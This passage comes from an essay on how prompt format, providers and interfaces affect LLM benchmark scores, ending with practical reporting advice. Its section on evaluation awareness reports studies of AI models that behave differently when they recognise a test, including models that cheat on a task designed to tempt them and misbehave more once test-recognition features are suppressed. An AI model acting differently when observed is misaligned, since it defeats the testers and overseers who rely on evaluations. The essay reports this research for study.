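Here a is the strength of the feature, d is the direction it adds to the vector, and u is the direction that makes the letter more probable. Features that were most active on the multiple-choice instructions supplied 93.2 percent of the total in the 4B model and 91.9 percent in the 12B model, while the medical features supplied none.

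The total counts pushes in both directions, even when they cancel out. It also leaves out the effects of later layers, and the 12B model has 17 layers after the one measured. When the researchers looked only at what separated the chosen letter from the runner-up, features that peaked in the case text supplied 22.6 percent in the 12B model. A feature that peaks on the instructions may also still carry clinical information. The instructions include the words "Go to the ER now", and a feature that responds to them could represent the model's decision about the patient.

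### Do models simply prefer certain letters?

The 4B model chose B too often, which could be an instance of a well-known bias. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and found that they favoured particular option letters. Moving every correct answer on MMLU to the same letter changed the scores dramatically:

| Model | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D |
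|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

A model answering a multiple-choice question might prefer the letter A or whichever option comes first. To tell these biases apart, Zheng and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the standard deviation across letters was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when they scrambled the labels, so that B could mark any line, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias was therefore mostly toward letters. Some other models, including LLaMA-30B, also favoured certain positions.

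Their correction, PriDe, treats the probability of each letter as a product:

P(letter) ∝ prior preference for the letter × belief in the option beside it

One method estimates the model's preference for certain option letters by rearranging the options on a small share of the questions, then divides that preference out of the model's answer probabilities on the rest. This is an early form of the output-mapping hypothesis, because it assumes that the model's belief about each option doesn't depend on its letter. *Look at the Text* objected that such work examined only first-token probabilities, and argued that written answers are more robust.

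Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested for the same bias by matching the four triage recommendations to the letters in all 23 other ways, which gave 1,380 prompts per model. The 4B model repeated its original recommendation 64.5 percent of the time, but repeated its original letter only 22.4 percent of the time, slightly below the 25 percent expected by chance. If it were just biased toward B, it would have kept choosing B whatever B stood for. The other two models showed a similar pattern.

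The shuffle rules out a fixed preference for a letter or a place in the list. It also raised the 4B model's accuracy from 55.0 to 69.8 percent, close to its free-text score, so the original pairing of letters and recommendations evidently caused most of the model's deficit. Nobody has shown why, but later letters stand for more urgent recommendations in the original key, and every shuffle breaks that pattern. The model may have treated the letters as a scale and chosen too low on it.

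The answer key can't explain the other two models' results. With shuffled options, the 12B model still scored 4.6 points higher than in free text, and Qwen scored 7.1 points higher.

### Changing the internal state

The probes and feature counts show only which signals accompany an answer. To find out which ones produce it, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

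Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried this on the 4B model. They removed the three features most closely aligned with the difference between the formats, and separately subtracted the average difference, at up to four times its normal size. At most 2 of the 60 letters changed, both from one acceptable level to another. But removing the features took away only about 0.4 percent of a vector's length on average, and the largest subtraction amounted to only 6.7 percent. The result doesn't support the idea that these features cause the format effect, but a stronger intervention might.

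Other attempts to correct triage answers by altering a model's internal state have also mostly failed. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a gap of more than 50 points between what they could read about clinical hazards from a model's internal state and what the model answered. Of the four methods for altering that state, only one corrected more errors than it introduced, and it fixed fewer than a quarter of the missed hazards.

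Simpler questions give clearer evidence of a separate output step. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B on four-option science questions and on a task of copying a colour from the prompt. Just after the last option, a probe could identify the correct option but not the letter the model needed to write. When the researchers reassigned the letters, the probe at this point still followed the option's content, while probes near the end of the prompt followed the new letter. The models seem to pick an option first and attach a letter to it later.

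Wong and colleagues then used activation patching, which copies part of the internal state from one run into another. Copying the probe's signal right after the options had almost no effect on the answer, but copying it at the opening bracket just before the letter had a large effect. A probe can therefore detect the correct option at a point where changing that signal barely affects the answer. This is a reason to be cautious about every probe result on the triage cases.

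Changing only the answer slot can also greatly change a model's score. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), models read short stories whose facts contradict common sense, such as a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Qwen2.5 7B scored 26.3 percent when asked whether one thing caused the other, and 98.8 percent when it chose between two arrows labelled A and B. The story was the same, but choosing between arrows is also a slightly different question.

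Across eight models, probes recovered the answer that fits the story at least 96.9 percent of the time, while yes-or-no answers were right 35 to 52.5 percent of the time. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that question format partly confounds this probe. On stricter items built to avoid the problem, Qwen2.5 14B's yes-or-no answers were all correct too, leaving no gap between the probe results and the answers.

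They also took 42 questions that Qwen2.5 7B had answered wrongly and replaced the last token's state in one late layer with the state from a matching common-sense question. This corrected 57 percent of the answers, while pushing the state along a single direction had no detectable effect. But because the new state came from a different question, it may have carried over that question's answer rather than helped the model use what it already knew about the story.

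Evidence from simple word tasks complicates a pure output-mapping account. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave four Llama and Qwen models examples of a relation, such as a word and its opposite, as open questions or as multiple choice. They used patching to find the attention components that most increased the probability of the right answer, then summed those components' outputs into a vector. For the same relation, the vectors from the two formats were nearly unrelated. A separate set of components represented the relation similarly in both formats.

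When added to a new prompt for the word "salty", the answer-driving vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 percentage points, while the more stable vector from the same prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. The models contain a version of the relation that barely depends on format, as output mapping requires, but the components that contribute most to the answer mix the relation with the format. Both sets of components are in similar layers, so understanding and formatting are not cleanly separated by layer.

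Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, make a broader case for representation shift in models of up to 4 billion parameters. They found that the vectors for two prompts with the same meaning moved further apart from layer to layer. But vectors usually grow longer through the layers, which would widen the distance even if their directions stayed the same. They also found that forcing the two vectors to be equal at one layer made the outputs more alike, but this should happen whatever caused the vectors to differ.

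For the triage cases, Fraile Navarro and colleagues plan to patch between matched prompts, copying the model's whole state at the last token from one prompt to the other. If the state from a free-text prompt made the 4B model choose the letter that matches its free-text recommendation, that would place much of the format effect at this token. A failure would be harder to interpret, because later layers can still draw on the patient's message through attention.

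## What can a score under one format say about use under another?

Triage scores from exam-style prompts are of limited help to a hospital that plans to use a model in a chat window. Measurements of the model's internals can't yet show whether it will judge patients as well in conversation, so the hospital has to measure its accuracy under several formats. The right way to summarise those scores depends on what the hospital wants to claim.

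### Matching the summary to the claim

A model's score under its best format is enough to support the claim that it can do a task at all, because the model needs to succeed under only one format. A claim about how often the model will work requires an average across formats, weighted by each format's share of real use. A claim that people can rely on the model however they ask requires its accuracy under the worst format that someone might plausibly use. A claim that one model is better than another requires testing both under the same formats, since otherwise a difference between prompts could be mistaken for a difference between models.

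These summaries can disagree. The figures in this table are invented:

| Format (invented example) | Share of use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question, letter answer | 5% | 92% | 78% |
| Short chat question | 60% | 72% | 84% |
| Pasted document, then a question | 25% | 70% | 76% |
| Question with a JSON answer | 10% | 64% | 48% |

The choice of summary decides which model wins:

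| Claim | Summary | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can do the task | Best format | 92% | 84% | A |
| It will usually work | Average weighted by use | 71.7% | 78.1% | B |
| People can rely on it | Worst format | 64% | 48% | A |
| It is the better model | Same formats, side by side | Ahead in two | Ahead in two | Neither |

A simple average of the four formats would put A ahead, 74.5 percent to 71.5, but these users don't use the formats equally often. Other users would need different weights. For example, a company whose software requests JSON 60 percent of the time and sends short chat questions otherwise would get 67.2 percent from A and 62.4 from B.

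The summaries disagree because of an interaction between model and format, which means that the same change of format affects the two models differently. Each score in the table is a sum of four parts:

accuracy(model, format) = overall average + model effect + format effect + interaction

The overall average is 73 percent. Across the formats, model A averages 1.5 points above that and model B 1.5 points below, while scores on exam questions are 12 points higher than on the average format. A's predicted score on exam questions is therefore 73 + 1.5 + 12 = 86.5 percent. A scored 92, and the 5.5-point difference is the interaction. On short chat questions, A's interaction is −7.5 points. If every interaction were zero, A would lead by exactly 3 points under every format, and therefore also on the best format, the worst format and any weighted average.

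A leaderboard can therefore rank models correctly with prompts that nobody uses, provided the interactions between model and format are small. A format that is equally hard for two models lowers both scores without changing the gap between them. The leaderboard still can't show how often either model will succeed in use. When the interactions are large, the ranking fails too, as in the invented table, where A leads by 14 points on exam questions and trails by 6.4 in use. The ranking also changed on AcuityBench's medical cases, where Claude Opus 4.7 fell from first place with letter answers to sixth in conversation.

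A tester who hasn't tried every format can still set limits on a model's average score. Suppose they tested only chat questions and pasted documents, which make up 85 percent of use. Those formats contribute 60.7 points to A's average. The other 15 percent can add anything from 0 to 15 points, so A's average must lie between 60.7 and 75.7 percent. B's must lie between 69.4 and 84.4 percent. The ranges overlap, so this tester couldn't tell which model would succeed more often.

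### Finding the weights

Usage weights are hard to get, and they change. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that 0.51 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was above 5 percent, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide how to vote. These figures describe topics, not formats, but when a topic's share grows tenfold within weeks, the ways people usually ask about it probably become more common too. An average weighted by use should therefore state when the usage was measured.

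It also needs a defined group of users. If a model answers 67 percent of voting questions and 90 percent of all other questions correctly, the voting questions, at their October share, lower its overall average by about a tenth of a point. An average meant to show how well the model serves voters should therefore include only their questions.

*Beyond Static Snapshots* (Henry, 2026) uses the term "distributional invalidity" for a mismatch between test inputs and the inputs a model gets in use. It proposes studying real interactions and building test sets in which each feature is as common as it is in use. But matching each feature separately isn't enough if features interact. In the replication of the ChatGPT Health study, the overall deficit appeared only when patient wording and free-text answers were combined. A test set could have the right shares of patient wording and free-text answers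 but hardly any prompts with both.

Replaying real conversations avoids this problem, because each one has its own combination of features. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes identifying details from recent conversations, keeps the opening of each fixed and has a new model continue from there, to predict how often the model will misbehave after release. Measuring accuracy this way would be harder, since most real questions come without an answer key. Users also wrote their later messages in response to an older model, and might have written something else to the new one.

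Outside testers generally can't use the method because user conversations are private, and laboratories usually can't share them with academics or safety organisations, as OpenAI acknowledges. The companies that sell a model are therefore often the only ones that can measure how well it works in ordinary use.

### The same weights from different providers

A developer's published score for a downloadable model may not describe the service a customer buys. Other companies host the model and sell access to it, and each company's software can turn the same list of messages into a different string.

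Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, noticed that Kimi K2's performance varied between providers and released an open-source test so that customers could compare them. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* announced that the test now covers the reasoning version. The latest results focus on tool calls, which are requests that a model writes in a fixed format for another program, such as a search engine, to carry out. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it gains if competing providers look unreliable. But anyone can run the test, and Moonshot also cites an independent evaluation by Andon Labs.

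vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces trouble of this kind on one widely used serving program. Its author ran Moonshot's test on vLLM, hoping to match the near-perfect results from Moonshot's own service. The main advice that came out of the debugging is to use copies of Kimi K2 whose chat template dates from after a particular update. Someone who downloaded the model earlier and never refreshed it has a model with the same name and an older template. Two providers can therefore both truthfully advertise Kimi K2 and send it different prompts.

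The template is only one possible cause. Many providers quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. In August 2025, Willison remarked that even knowing the quantization may not be enough to predict how a hosted model will perform. AI laboratories tend to release weights with loose instructions for a single platform and leave others to work out the rest. Tool calls are especially easy to break because the provider has to reproduce the exact convention the model learned.

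Customers usually can't see the string a provider sends to the model, but they can often check its length, since many interfaces report the number of input tokens. If the same messages come to 212 tokens on the developer's service and 213 on another, the services may have rendered them differently, perhaps with a second start token. Equal counts don't prove that the strings match. Someone with access to the provider's machines could separate the effect of the template from that of quantization by running the provider's template on the original weights, then the original template on the provider's weights.

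A full check takes a lot of computing. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that a complete run of its newer provider test took about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, or about 240 GPU-hours. Moonshot now gives providers early access to models so they can find faults before customers do, and it plans to keep a public leaderboard of the results.

### Developer interfaces and consumer products

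People can also use a closed model in more than one way. Programmers call it through a developer interface, while the public uses an app or website that may add a system prompt, a search tool and its own safeguards. Testers often prefer the developer interface because it is easier to automate, but a score obtained there may not apply to the app or website.

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, on questions about voting and the candidates in 63 close races. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 percent of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. About 6 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong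 or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten.

Gardner's announcement doesn't say whether the questions went through the public apps or through developer interfaces. If some went through a developer interface, those answers may have lacked safeguards that voters would have had in the apps, and the error rates may not apply to the apps. A tester could check this by sending every question through both routes on the same day, since voting information changes, and having people mark the answers without knowing which route produced them.

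The test questions may also differ from what people ask chatbots. The researchers copied them exactly from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people type into a search box. That wording suits the two Google search features in the test, but people may write to a chatbot in full sentences and mention their own county or circumstances. The error rate for such messages could be higher or lower. Asking the same voting questions in Spanish instead of English raised the share of answers that were refusals, errors or blanks from 14 to 32 percent.

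A product built on a model doesn't necessarily perform better than the model alone. Under the same prompt, ChatGPT Health missed far more emergencies than the six models in the replication did, though the underlying models also differed.

### Recognising a test or recognising its layout

A test score may also fail to carry over to ordinary use because the model recognises the test and behaves differently in it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It is difficult to study because test questions are usually formatted differently from ordinary requests.

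Researchers often train a linear probe on a model's internal vectors to tell test questions from ordinary requests. The test questions typically come from benchmarks with lettered options or another standard layout, while the ordinary requests come from chat logs. If the probe also works on new prompts, researchers may conclude that the model represents whether it is being tested, even though the probe could be telling the prompts apart by layout alone.

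Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two possibilities using Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment had four sets of prompts, so that both tests and ordinary requests appeared in both layouts. A language model rewrote suitable chat requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without adding anything about a test. One probe learned from the two usual sets, benchmark questions and chat requests, and another learned from all four. The table shows how many prompts each probe labelled as tests:

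| Prompts | Source | Layout | Probe trained on two sets | Probe trained on four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat requests | Ordinary use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten chat requests | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual training produced a probe that detects benchmark layout. It labelled almost all the chat requests rewritten in that layout as tests, but none of the test prompts in casual form. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and chat requests. Formal tone doesn't explain it either, because the probe labelled almost none of the requests as tests when they were rewritten in academic prose with their structure unchanged. Some rewrites had accidentally included an answer, which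 masked part of the effect. The probe labelled only 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers.

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying idea of an evaluation, but the evidence for that is weaker. The prompts used to score it came from the same four sets as its training prompts, so it may have learned features specific to each source. For instance, one language model wrote all the rewrites, which could have given them a recognisable style. The dialogue test is also a doubtful example of a casual test, because a single opening line reveals little about its source. Neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from two safety tests, AdvBench and HarmBench, as a test. Many safety prompts read like plain requests, but a probe that had learned what tests have in common should still have identified some of them.

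The experiment therefore undermines a common kind of evidence for evaluation awareness. It doesn't show that models fail to recognise tests, and Devbunova doesn't claim this. The study used only linear probes on one fairly small model.

### Suspicion in the model's own words

Other evidence comes from text that models write, so a badly trained probe can't account for it. Models often write that an interaction is an evaluation and speculate about its objective, as Hsu and Arnesen report in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). The layout of the prompts may still cause this suspicion. If it does, the models are recognising the test from its layout, and a more natural layout might prevent that.

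Anyone using a score needs to know whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI says that such recognition has already influenced the results of some tests of model behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressed internal features associated with test recognition, including one for fake or suspicious content. According to the talk, the model then voiced less suspicion and misbehaved more. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because the experimenters changed the model's internal state and saw its behaviour change. But a feature for suspicious content may also make a model wary of fraud, and suppressing it would remove that caution too.

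Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. During long tasks, the models had to decide what to do when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest in the models that most often wrote down a mistaken guess about what the test was for.

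Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told about the test. Telling them only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them its objective changed the success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect objectives had opposite effects. A tester who only asks whether a model suspects a test could therefore miss what the model believes the test measures, which matters more.

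A smaller experiment on a newer model fits this finding. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt models into cheating, run with and without one extra line at the top of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line left the task itself unchanged, so it counts as a change of format. With it, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The line reveals both that the task is part of a benchmark and what the benchmark measures, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison used a single environment.

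These experiments measure behaviour, so they don't show that a model gets better at arithmetic or medicine when it recognises a test. A tester measuring behaviour can run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and report both results. Changing the prompt's layout separately would show whether layout is one of those signs.

### What to report and what it costs

Many published scores lack basic information about uncertainty. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For each benchmark result in their survey, they recorded the dataset version and test conditions where the study gave them. They avoided comparing numbers from different papers if the procedures differed enough to change what the numbers measured.

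The problems described above suggest a fuller list:

| What to report | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| The claim, the summary that fits it and the list of formats, all fixed before the first run | A little planning |
| One complete prompt as the model received it, with its tokens, template version and system prompt | Almost nothing for an open model, but often impossible for a closed one |
| The provider, interface, date, model version and length limit | Almost nothing |
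| Each model's score under each format, on the same questions | A full run for every added format |
| The share of replies that the software couldn't read or that hit the length limit | Only the counting |
| A sample of replies marked by people who don't know the right answer or the score | Several days of readers' time |
| Margins of error, with repeated runs if replies vary | Two or more extra runs |
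| New scores for the best and worst formats on fresh questions | More questions |
| For claims about use, dated weights and a trial through the actual product | Usage data that outsiders may not have |

Testing two models on 500 questions in four formats, with three runs in each format, produces 12,000 replies, compared with 1,000 for a single run in one format. If two people each read 50 replies per model and format, at two minutes a reply, each needs a little over 13 hours.

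Detecting an interaction, where a change of format affects one model more than another, takes more questions than measuring one model's accuracy. If a model gets about 75 percent of 500 questions right, the 95 percent margin of error on its score is 3.8 points. The margin is 5.4 points for the gap between two such models and 7.6 points for the change in that gap from one format to another. These margins are calculated as if every score were independent, and giving both models the same questions usually narrows the last two.

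A tester with little money can start with 100 questions per format. The difference between two formats then has a margin of error of about 12 points, which is small enough to detect a broken template or a sudden failure with JSON but too large to detect a five-point difference. The remaining budget can go to the formats that are relevant to the claim. Someone who only wants to show that a model can do a task needs one format that works and fresh questions to confirm the result, and doesn't need to weight formats by usage or find the worst case. Showing that the model is reliable takes more testing, because another format could always reveal a new failure.

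Official guidance leaves these choices largely to the tester. In the post *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute offers to help companies establish practices that could later inform formal technical standards, and says it does not want to impose requirements on developers. Ulurmak and Kurban cite the European Union's AI Act and guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, as reasons to produce test evidence that people can interpret. But in the sources they reviewed, they found no single protocol that covered the different aspects of safety and had been applied consistently across the leading models.
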